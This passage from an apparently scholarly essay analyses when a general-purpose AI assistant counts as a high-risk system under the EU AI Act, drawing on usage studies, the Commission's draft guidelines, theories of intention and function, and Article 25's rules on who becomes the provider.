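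In June 2025 people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on these plans, up from 451 million in June 2024. About 73% were unrelated to paid work, up from 53%. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up about 77% of conversations. Among narrower categories, tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, programming for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

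None of the study's 24 topic categories is about hiring. A request to rank applicants might be counted under data analysis, summaries or advice, depending on its wording. The categories also fit Annex III poorly in education. The Annex covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at educational institutions. This could include some of what OpenAI counts as tutoring or teaching, but not explaining algebra to someone at home. A topic statistic can therefore be accurate without showing whether people use the assistant in legally sensitive ways.

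For the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its assistant, Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time, and classified what Claude produced. About 93% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products had an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Anthropic cautions that the type of output does not reveal its purpose. Plans and strategies, for example, were 44% work-related and 49% personal. A single shortlist of applicants could be classified as a document, an analysis or a recommendation.

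Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Both figures are well below the 73% of ChatGPT messages that were unrelated to work, although the categories and dates differ. Chatterji and colleagues found a wider gap in programming, which accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but, in earlier Anthropic data, 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute this gap partly to differences between the products' users. Two assistants with similar abilities can evidently have different typical uses, which is a reason not to infer one's use from the other's.

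The same report shows that counting people can give a different result from counting sessions. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 frequent Claude users in its linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. An authority that inferred Claude's uses from its users' jobs would greatly overestimate how much managers use it for management.

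Anthropic reports how many tokens (the small units of text a model processes and generates) different uses consume, but not how much revenue they bring in. Among work-related conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. If customers pay by the token, one app conversation could therefore bring in as much revenue as fifteen explanations. If subscribers pay a flat fee, token use reflects the provider's costs better than its income.

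Token counts also do not measure how sensitive a task is. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although a mistake about medicines could be far more serious. Ranking a few short CVs would probably use few tokens too.

The share of people who use AI for a purpose and the share of messages devoted to it differ most for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Companionship therefore looks like a typical use of AI among young people, but it looks marginal when measured by share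 of messages. OpenAI's figures are 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% for games and role play.

Both results could be right. If a third of an assistant's users devoted one message in twenty to companionship, and everyone sent the same number of messages, companionship would make up less than 2% of the total. The studies also differ in whom they covered and how they measured use. Gallup asked young people to describe their own use of any AI product, while OpenAI classified adults' messages to ChatGPT, and people may not think of a conversation about their relationships as companionship. People who used AI companions reported more loneliness in Gallup's study, but this does not show that the companions caused it.

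Measured uses of a product can vary with whose conversations are sampled, even when the categories stay the same. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. These conversations were more work-oriented than OpenAI's global data, but writing made up a similar share of the work-related ones, at 38% compared with OpenAI's 40%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reused OpenAI's topic categories to find out what OpenAI's overall figures miss. However, it changed the definition of "expressing" from anything that is neither a question nor a task to the sharing of emotions, statements or reflections, and even a small change like this can affect how common a use appears to be.

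### A tiny share of a very large number

A use can be too rare to be typical and still affect many people. OpenAI's study gives no figure for hiring, so this example assumes one. In June 2025 people sent about 716 million work-related messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Suppose that one in 10,000 of those messages was a request for help ranking job applicants, and that each shortlist took four messages and covered 20 applicants. ChatGPT would then have helped rank about 358,000 applicants a day.

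| Step | Calculation | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about ranking applicants | 716 million ÷ 10,000 | 71,600 |
| Shortlists | 71,600 ÷ 4 | 17,900 |
| Assessments of applicants | 17,900 × 20 | 358,000 |
| Assessments in the EU, if it has a tenth of the total | 358,000 ÷ 10 | 35,800 |

Ranking applicants would account for fewer than three in every 100,000 messages, but the assistant would assess applicants about 13 million times a year in the EU alone. Some people would be counted many times because they had applied for several jobs, and some employers would ignore the results. If the true share were a tenth of the assumed one, there would still be about 1.3 million assessments a year.

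The example shows why typical use is a poor test for the high-risk tier. People do not typically use this assistant for hiring, and its provider could truthfully say so. But Annex III does not require a use to be typical, and the harm to an applicant who loses an interview is the same even if most people use the assistant for other things.

Such a use would also be hard to detect. OpenAI's sample contained about 366,000 work-related messages, so on these assumptions only about 37 of them would be about ranking applicants. A classifier that wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 of the other messages would add about 366 false cases, and roughly nine in ten of the messages it flagged would be errors. OpenAI also withheld the figures for any broad work activity with fewer than 100 users in the sample, so hiring would be missing from the published results if it were one of those activities.

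### Problems with relying on usage

This approach is difficult to apply to a company's first product, which has no record of use when the provider has to classify it. Millikan's derived functions can give the product a purpose, but only by returning to the maker's intention. The problem is smaller for a new version of an existing assistant, since the provider can look at how people used the previous version.

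Data on past use can also go out of date quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use in the year to July 2025, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Image use jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released new tools for making images. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who joined at the same time sent more messages as the months passed, which they attribute to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing abilities. If an assistant's risk tier depended on typical use, the tier could change from one quarter to the next without the provider changing anything.

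A second difficulty is that a provider may not want its product used in a common way. If frequency of use determined purpose, enough persistent recruiters could turn the assistant in Case C into a hiring product against its provider's wishes. The provider would then owe duties because of conduct it had tried to prevent. The historical theories avoid this result where the provider really resists. Refusing recruiters' requests makes the product less useful to them, so their business is unlikely to explain why the provider keeps selling it.

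A provider that only pretends to resist a use has a weaker defence under a theory of selected function. Like the makers of cotton buds, it might publish a warning and continue to profit from customers who ignore it. Suppose an assistant's terms exclude hiring, but recruiters account for a large part of its income and the provider has repeatedly postponed a filter that would block them. Ranking applicants then helps to explain why the provider keeps selling the assistant and why it has no filter. A theory of selected function can therefore count ranking applicants as a function of the assistant, while the legal definition in Article 3(12) may miss this use if the provider's materials never mention recruitment favourably.

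Providers also see only part of what happens. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer figures understate total use at work and in education, because they exclude enterprise and education products and its coding tool, Codex. One might expect many recruiters to use the enterprise products. The provider of the open-weight model in Case E sees even less, since people can run the model on their own computers without sending anything back.

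Regulators and independent researchers depend heavily on what the companies choose to share. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a handful of laboratories hold most usage data, and that public datasets are skewed towards casual use. The Australian results suggest that this skew is not the same everywhere, which makes it harder to correct for. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude, but it collected the data for them.

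A rule that relied on usage would give providers a reason to collect less data on how people use their products. If evidence that recruiters use an assistant to rank applicants could move the assistant into the high-risk tier, its provider might sort messages into broad categories such as "writing" and "advice", or stop classifying them. An authority could counter this by setting the categories itself and requiring every large provider to report usage in each one, including usage by business customers. It would still need other evidence about models that people run offline.

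## Whether a foreseeable use counts as an intended one

Even without studying how people use its product, the provider of a popular assistant can foresee that some customers will use it to rank job applicants. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider intends, not on what it expects. But the European Commission mentions foreseeable uses in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems when it explains the purpose of general-purpose systems. Software companies have objected that this would make almost every capable assistant high-risk.

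### Status of the draft guidelines

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines, so its draft of 19 May is still the latest text. The Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 set by Article 6(5) of the AI Act. It consulted the public in mid-2025, held workshops that December, and took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, a month longer than first planned. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

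The final version will not be binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's AI Office will supervise many assistants and is unlikely to ignore the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees may have to go to court.

### What paragraphs 10 to 12 require

In paragraph 10, the Commission quotes the Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended uses without ambiguity. Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have several purposes, including general-purpose systems, and its main rule has two conditions:

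- The provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions.
- The materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses.

If both conditions hold, the Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses. It says this applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

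A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses merely by saying so in its terms of service if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The Commission's list of materials includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not mention. A broad promise in a contract can therefore count against a provider, and an exclusion in a usage policy can help the provider if the other materials are consistent with it.

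Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, published two days after the draft, points out that under paragraph 12 a general-purpose assistant with no stated limits starts inside Annex III, and its provider has to take it out. Some people may have assumed that an assistant with no particular purpose was outside Annex III until somebody gave it one.

Other parts of the draft limit the possible justifications for this rule. The European Commission calls intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. It also equates "intended to be used" with the intended purpose "as defined by the provider". The provider must assess that purpose before the product goes on sale, whether or not anyone is using it yet. These passages rule out a separate test of what the system can do, so paragraph 12 must describe what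 the provider intends rather than create an additional ground for high-risk status.

### The argument, premise by premise

The Commission does not set out its reasoning in full. Applied to an assistant like the one in Case A, which the provider markets for everything, the argument seems to be:

1. A system is high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III and no exception applies.
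2. A system's intended purpose consists of the uses that the provider's materials specify.
3. The provider's materials present this assistant as suitable for any task and exclude nothing.
4. Materials that present a system in this way specify every high-risk use that is feasible and reasonably foreseeable.
5. Ranking job applicants is a feasible and reasonably foreseeable use of this assistant, and no exception applies.
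6. The assistant is therefore high-risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 comes from the Act, premise 3 describes the case, and hardly anyone would dispute premise 5. Premise 2 paraphrases Article 3(12). One could dispute premise 2 by drawing on Boine and Rolnick's view that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, but that view fits Case A poorly.

Premise 4 is the controversial one. In legislation, "deemed" often introduces a legal fiction, such as treating a letter as delivered three days after posting. Non-binding guidelines can't create a fiction that the Act does not contain, so premise 4 has to be a correct reading of Article 3(12). One possible defence is that a provider that intends its assistant for any use intends it for each use. Another is that a provider that foresees a use and sells the assistant anyway intends that use.

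### From "any use" to "each use"

A taxi driver who will take passengers anywhere in the city has a conditional intention to drive to each address if a passenger asks. Until someone asks for the cemetery, the driver does not intend to go there. Similarly, the provider in Case A intends the assistant to help with whatever task a customer chooses, but does not intend customers to choose any particular task.

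A conditional intention may still be enough for product law. Airbags are intended for crashes, even though carmakers hope that nobody will crash, so a product can be intended for a use that its maker would rather avoid. And if a city had special rules for taxis that offer trips to the airport, the rules would presumably apply to a driver who offered to go anywhere, even without mentioning the airport.

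The comparison with airbags is limited because engineers design and test airbags for crashes, while the provider in Case A may have done nothing about hiring. "Any task" also leaves out the specific context and conditions that Article 3(12) makes part of a purpose. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the provider had each task in mind.

The step is much stronger as an interpretation of what the provider has told its customers. If a provider says its assistant is suitable for every office task, and ranking applicants is an office task, it can't deny that the assistant is suitable for ranking applicants without contradicting itself. Article 3(12) relies on the provider's statements as evidence of its intention, so it is reasonable to hold the provider to what those statements imply. Similarly, under EU consumer law, courts interpret an unclear written term in a consumer contract in the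 consumer's favour, partly because the business could have written it more clearly.

Whether a general claim covers a specific use depends on its wording. "Handles every task in your HR department" clearly covers ranking applicants. "Can do anything" is closer to a boast that buyers don't take literally. DLA Piper observed that many providers' marketing already names recruitment. In those cases, an authority barely needs to infer the use from a general claim.

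### From foreseeing a use to intending it

Philosophers and lawyers usually distinguish what people intend from what they foresee. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman compares two wartime bombers who both expect to kill the children in a school. One intends to kill them in order to terrorise the enemy. The other intends to destroy the munitions factory next door and only foresees that the explosion will kill the children.

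Bratman explains the difference by the role of intention in planning. People who intend a result look for ways to bring it about, reject plans that would get in the way, and adjust their behaviour if they seem likely to fail. The second bomber does none of this for the children's deaths, and would have no reason to follow the children if they left the school.

The same tests apply to an AI company. A provider that intends recruiters to rank applicants with its model will try to improve the rankings, avoid updates that would make them worse, and find out whether recruiters are satisfied. A provider that only foresees this use has no reason to do any of this. If every recruiter switched to another product, it would mind only the lost revenue.

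In criminal law, the doctrine of oblique intent treats foresight of a result as close to intention only if the result is virtually certain. The House of Lords applied this standard to murder in *R v Woollin* (1998). "Reasonably foreseeable" is a much weaker standard, because a sensible provider can foresee many uses that are far from certain.

For a product with enough customers, however, even a rare use becomes virtually certain. Suppose each customer independently has a probability *p* of ranking applicants with the assistant in a given year, and there are *n* customers. The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 100,000, the results are:

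| Customers | Chance that at least one ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1% |
| 100,000 | About 63% |
| 1,000,000 | About 99.995% |

If virtual certainty that a use will occur were enough to make it intended, a provider could come to intend a hiring use just by selling more subscriptions. It would also intend the frauds and forged school essays that some of its customers are equally certain to produce. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives knows that somebody will use one in a stabbing, but that doesn't make stabbing the knives' intended purpose. The virtual certainty rule in criminal law concerns the results of a defendant's own act, whereas a product's uses depend on the later choices of other people.

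A provider therefore does not intend a use merely because it foresees it, even when it is certain that the use will happen. US device regulators reached a similar position in 2021 on doctors' off-label use of authorised devices. Foresight can still help show intent when combined with other evidence. For example, if a provider knows that recruiters use its assistant and then writes adverts that appeal to them, the appeal is harder to explain as an accident. A provider may also be at fault for ignoring a harm that it foresaw, but that carelessness would not change what its product is for.

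The provider's claims are therefore the better basis for premise 4. Foreseeability then limits the consequences of a broad claim, so a provider that advertises an assistant "for everything" does not have to prepare for uses nobody could have expected.

### Function as a contribution to a larger system

The objection that the Commission has adopted a capability test is easier to assess with a definition of function that does rest on abilities. The best known is in Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), which is the basis for the system functions in Beth Preston's theory. On Cummins's account, a part of a larger system has the function of doing something if it can do it and that ability helps to explain how the system does something else. The heart's function is to pump because its ability to pump helps to explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen and nutrients around the body.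 This definition does not depend on a designer's intentions or a history of selection.

A firm's recruitment process is a larger system in this sense. It turns forty applications into one new employee by ranking the applications, interviewing the top five candidates and making an offer. If the firm uses an assistant for the ranking, the assistant's ability to rank helps explain how the firm chooses whom to interview. Ranking applicants is then one of the assistant's functions in that firm, though not in a firm that uses the same assistant only to write birthday poems.

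Critics object that this definition counts too many effects as functions. A heart's noise helps doctors diagnose disease, so producing noise seems to be a function of the heart within the larger system of a clinic. Cummins answers that an analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. This makes some functions more interesting than others, but a general assistant could still contribute to just as many larger systems.

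Like other accounts based on abilities, the definition also has difficulty with products that do not work. A hiring tool that ranks people at random would not have the function of identifying good applicants, although it is more dangerous to them than a tool that works.

Like Cummins's definition, the hiring entry in Annex III names a contribution (analysing and filtering applications) and the larger activity to which it contributes (recruitment). But the entry also requires that the system be *intended* for this. Cummins's definition also fits badly with the requirement to classify a product before it goes on sale, when the assistant is not yet part of any firm's recruitment process. An authority could ask only which processes the assistant might become part of, and for a capable assistant those would include almost every office process.

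A test based on what the assistant could do would give different results from the draft guidelines in several cases:

| Product | Capability test | Draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that ranks applicants well, sold for any task without limits | High-risk | High-risk |
| The same assistant, sold only for translating restaurant menus | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| The same assistant, sold for any task except those in Annex III, with consistent materials | High-risk | Not high-risk |
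| A hiring tool that ranks applicants at random | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The Commission has therefore not adopted a capability test. The assistant has the same abilities in the first three rows, but the result under the draft changes with the provider's materials. In practice, the two tests would still often give the same result. Few companies train a powerful general model for a narrow use such as translating menus, and if nearly every provider sold its assistant without limits on use, nearly every capable assistant would be in the first row.

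### The Act's own wording

Article 3(13) is the clearest evidence against equating foreseeable uses with intended ones. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If every foreseeable use were intended, nothing could meet this definition. That can't be right, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

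An employer who ranks applicants with an assistant sold for translating menus is misusing it, and the misuse may be foreseeable. Under Article 3(13), foreseeability alone is therefore not enough to make a use intended. This gives the provider in Case A limited help, because it presented its assistant as suitable for any task and so has no basis for calling the same use a misuse. Nor does Article 3(13) rule out paragraph 12, which requires a broad presentation and a lack of limits as well as foreseeability.

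Like Article 3(13), the amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 suggest that a foreseeable use is not automatically an intended one. The new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent treats an intended purpose and a reasonably foreseeable output as separate grounds, and adequate safeguards are a defence only on the second. If every foreseeable output counted as intended, this defence would be useless, because a provider with adequate safeguards would still break the ban on the first ground.

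The ban also shows that when legislators want to regulate a product for what it can do, they say so and attach conditions and a defence. Annex III contains nothing similar. This is only indirect evidence about the definition of intended purpose, which dates from 2024, but the legislators could have changed that definition when they wrote the ban and did not.

Article 25(1)(c) gives providers another argument. It transfers a provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. If all general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start, the quoted words would never apply. But they are compatible with paragraph 12, because a general-purpose system with consistent limits would not be high-risk until someone changed its purpose.

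Article 75(2) is more helpful to the Commission. It concerns general-purpose systems that "can be used directly by deployers for at least one purpose" that the Act classifies as high-risk. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. The July amendments changed other parts of Article 75, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows this paragraph unchanged. Its wording suggests that the legislators expected the high-risk rules to apply to some general-purpose systems that nobody had modified. Recital 85 supports this reading because it recognises that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves".

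The words "can be used" determine when authorities have to cooperate, not which systems are high-risk, although they look like a capability test. Article 75(3) refers to "the high-risk AI system", so the drafters could have used that simpler phrase in Article 75(2) if they had thought that every system it covers was high-risk. An authority might also suspect such a system of breaking a rule other than the high-risk requirements, such as the duty to mark AI-generated text. A general-purpose assistant that its provider openly advertises for hiring would come within Article 75(2) on any reading.

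Under these provisions, some general-purpose systems are not high-risk when they go on sale, and at least some probably are. The provisions do not settle whether an assistant without limits on its use is high-risk. That still depends on how much a general statement of purpose implies.

### BSA's objection

In its July reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with a later paragraph on combined systems, "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. The category would still exist, because the Act defines it by what a system can do, and a high-risk assistant would still be in it. But BSA is right that the words about general-purpose systems in Article 25(1)(c) would seldom matter if nearly all such systems were already high-risk.

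BSA wants contractual limits and acceptable use policies to count when providers classify their systems, and it asks for examples of sufficient limits. The request for examples is fair, since paragraph 12 has none. BSA also wants a system to stay out of the high-risk tier if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. A customer who then used it for a high-risk purpose would be responsible.

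The second proposal goes too far. Manufacturers do not design minibuses specifically for school trips, but a dealer can still sell one for that purpose. Likewise, saying that an assistant is "not specifically designed for hiring" does not rule out hiring as an intended use. The provider in Case A could add that statement to its documents, change nothing else and continue to sell the assistant to recruiters. If no general-purpose system could be high-risk as sold, Article 75(2) would also apply in very few cases.

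In a September 2026 paper that accuses the Commission of abandoning the Act's risk-based approach, BSA argues that the draft guidelines make a general-purpose system high-risk unless its provider consistently prevents every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA says no provider can technically do this, because such a system can serve so many purposes. Every general-purpose system would therefore be high-risk, and classification would depend on what a system can do rather than on its intended purpose.

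BSA is right that a provider can't block every high-risk use. Even an assistant that refuses to rank applicants may answer an employer who asks which of forty people has the most experience with forklifts. But in paragraph 12, the Commission asks whether the provider's materials limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, and it wants those limits clearly described. The word "prevents" is BSA's, not the Commission's. A provider that can't block every hiring request can still exclude hiring in its instructions, contracts and adverts. Annex III has only eight areas, so the provider could exclude all of them in a page or two. It might lose customers by doing so, but the exclusions are technically possible.

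### Dantas's reply

Dantas defends paragraph 12 against this kind of criticism in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts that advises the Commission, and attended its first meeting, where members discussed the draft. On Dantas's reading, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit or exclude the high-risk uses. The provider can comply with the high-risk rules for those uses or for the whole system, or offer a version that genuinely excludes them.

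This account is closer to the wording than BSA's because it keeps both of the Commission's conditions. However, Dantas goes beyond the wording by suggesting that providers should build technical barriers. Paragraph 12 is about how providers describe their products and does not mention refusals or filters.

In its chapter on elections, the Commission's draft excludes general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" from the entry on influencing elections, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026). One example is a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. The exclusion supports Dantas's view that what the product does should count. It also weakens BSA's claim that providers would have to prevent every use, since safeguards can be sufficient without being perfect. The final guidelines should explain whether such safeguards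 are necessary or only helpful in hiring and the other areas.

Dantas argues that providers can restrict their models, pointing out that ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make bombs or biological weapons. Companies can train models to refuse, but the comparison makes the task look too easy. People have repeatedly found ways around such refusals. Hiring requests are also harder to recognise than requests for bomb-making instructions, because they resemble ordinary work. A jobseeker may ask how well their CV fits a vacancy, and a manager may ask for a summary of a colleague's experience before a meeting. A filter strict enough to stop most recruiters would also turn away many people with harmless requests.

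Dantas is more persuasive in arguing that providers should instead challenge the list of high-risk uses. A company that thinks marking students' work with AI is safe enough can ask the Commission to change the list, which the Act allows under certain conditions. The debate would then be about the risks of that particular use, which a provider avoids discussing when it argues that a general-purpose assistant has no high-risk purpose.

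### Other responses to the draft

The software industry is divided over paragraph 12. The App Association is a trade group for small developers, many of whom build narrow products on other companies' models. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the group asks the Commission to confirm that the stated purpose of such a product determines its risk tier, not the "hypothetical or theoretical capabilities" of the model underneath. It treats paragraph 12 as a basis for this request, while BSA treats the paragraph as a threat. The wording supports the App Association, because the paragraph's rule applies only to systems that providers present as broadly applicable.

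The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, told the Commission that general-purpose models may become high-risk when somebody deploys them, even if the original provider did not intend this. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the group wants clearer rules on when a deployer takes over the provider's duties. Like BSA, CDT Europe wants to look at what customers do, but it does not share BSA's wish for a smaller high-risk tier, and it criticises several of the Commission's exclusions as too generous. Its deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became one of the Advisory Forum's two co-chairs in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

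The chapter on elections also contains evidence about foresight. European Partnership for Democracy quotes the Commission's exclusion of general recommender systems, which choose what to show people online and "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". Providers can easily foresee that influence, but the Commission excludes the systems because their providers do not directly intend them to influence elections. Treating foresight as intention for assistants but not for recommender systems would be inconsistent, so Paragraph 12 is easier to defend if it depends on what providers of assistants claim.

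### What "in particular" should mean

BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses, but this would probably not help its members. The rule that makes an unlimited system high-risk is in the previous sentence, which would remain. On the most sensible reading, the sentence BSA wants deleted narrows that rule to uses that the system can perform and that people are likely to try. Without it, a provider that advertised a chatbot for "any task" might be responsible for high-risk uses that the chatbot could not perform.

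The words "in particular" cause the problem because they make foreseeability look like an example or even a separate ground for high-risk status. The Commission could fix this by writing that an unlimited system's purpose includes high-risk uses *only* where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A foreseeable use would then count as intended only if the provider's own claims covered it, which would preserve the distinction in Article 3(13). Providers that market an assistant as suitable for everything would still have to limit that claim or prepare for its consequences.

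## When a customer, user or agent changes the purpose

Customers can use an AI assistant to rank job applicants even if its provider excludes hiring in every document it publishes. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer who does this may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16. These rules will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so no employer has yet become a provider in this way.

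### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) covers distributors, importers, deployers and any "other third-party". In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, one of them becomes the provider if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modify a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- modify the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

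If a recruitment agency sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own name, the agency is the provider even if it has made no technical changes. The two firms can allocate the provider's obligations differently by contract.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Suppose an employer retrains a CV-ranking tool on its own past decisions, and the tool becomes less accurate for older applicants. If the maker had planned for and assessed such retraining, the maker remains the provider. Otherwise, the employer becomes the provider. A school that adapted the same tool to mark exams would also become the provider, because it would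 have replaced one high-risk purpose with another.

A change of purpose is the most relevant of the three for assistants, and whether it can happen depends on the limits the first provider set. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, an assistant sold without consistent limits is already high-risk. An employer who ranks applicants with it is using it as intended and is only a deployer. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. These duties are much lighter than the provider's. If the provider consistently excludes hiring, it avoids the heavier duties, which can instead fall on an employer who ignores the exclusion.

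### What the first provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), once somebody else becomes the provider, the first provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. In July 2026, the European Union specified that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets.

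None of this help is available if the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is carelessly worded, because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider. On a literal reading, a company would remain the provider if a customer ignored its ban on high-risk uses, but would be released if it had never imposed a ban. The exception then mentions only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, so the legislators almost certainly meant to remove only that duty.

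Even on the sensible reading, an employer that ranks applicants with an assistant whose provider forbids it is in an awkward position. The employer has to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements, but the first provider, which knows most about the system, does not have to give it any information. This is fair to the first provider, which should not have to assist a use it has forbidden, but it does not help the applicants, who had no say in either company's decision.

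Article 25(4) might give the employer another way to get information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. There is no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, but such a supplier would probably close the employer's account rather than sign an agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt from Article 25(4), but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open-source.

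In its May draft, the European Commission repeats the three circumstances and promises separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detailed examples. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list of planned guidance, includes these guidelines and another set on substantial modification. Neither appears to have been published as of early December 2026, so companies have no official explanation of what counts as modifying a purpose.

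### From a contract to a single request

The phrase "modify the intended purpose" in Article 25(1)(c) is puzzling because Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider intends. An employer can use the system for something else, but that doesn't change what the provider intended. The provision makes sense only if someone other than the provider can give the system a new purpose in roughly the way a provider does, by specifying a use and its context. Several things a customer might do resemble this to varying degrees.

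| What happens | Example | Does it give the assistant a hiring purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A reseller agrees to supply the assistant to an agency for ranking applicants | Yes, even without a technical change |
| Fine-tuning | An employer trains the model further on its past shortlists | Probably, but training it on the firm's writing style would not |
| System prompt | An employer writes standing instructions to score each CV against a vacancy | Probably, because they resemble instructions for use |
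| Workflow | Software sends every application to the assistant and files the score | Probably, even if nobody has written down the purpose |
| Single request | A manager pastes in forty applications and asks for the best five | Doubtful |

If the assistant's maker signs a contract to supply it for ranking applicants, the maker has changed its own product's purpose and remains the provider. Article 25 is relevant only when someone else agrees to supply the assistant for that use.

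Fine-tuning alters the model, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to give the model a sensitive use. An employer can create an effective hiring tool with just a paragraph of standing instructions. Even extensive retraining may have nothing to do with a sensitive use. Fine-tuning is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what the employer wanted.

When a manager makes a single hiring request, it is more natural to say that the manager has used the assistant for hiring than that the manager has modified its purpose. A provider has to complete a conformity assessment before a system goes into service, so if the request counted as a modification, the manager would have to complete one before sending it. The assistant might also cease to be a hiring system a minute later, when the next message asked for something unrelated. On the other hand, a rejected applicant is no better off because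 the manager typed the request only once. If only saved instructions counted, a firm could also avoid provider duties by retyping the same prompt every week.

An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants for every vacancy, rather than just once, has given it a continuing role in recruitment, whether or not anyone has saved the prompt. An authority can identify the context and conditions of that use. The drawback of this reading is that nobody has high-risk duties for a one-off use, unless the assistant was already high-risk when the employer bought it.

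### Whether the user decides what a general tool is for

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that users, rather than the provider, define the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot "in the regulatory sense", because they choose what to do with it. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may therefore take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

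This describes well how people use assistants, but it fits poorly with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. It would be circular to reply that the user's intention counts because the user becomes the provider, since the user becomes the provider only by modifying the purpose. DLA Piper also thinks the Commission's draft largely confirms its view, while acknowledging that paragraph 12 complicates it. The complication is considerable, because under that paragraph someone who uses an unrestricted assistant to rank applicants has not modified anything.

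BSA, the software trade association, comes close to treating any high-risk use by a customer as a modification. In its September paper, it reads the Act as holding responsible any company that acquires somebody else's low-risk product and "puts it to a high-risk use". BSA wants that company to be solely responsible as the provider, arguing that a single accountable company serves regulators and the public better than sharing responsibility with a supplier that had no part in the change.

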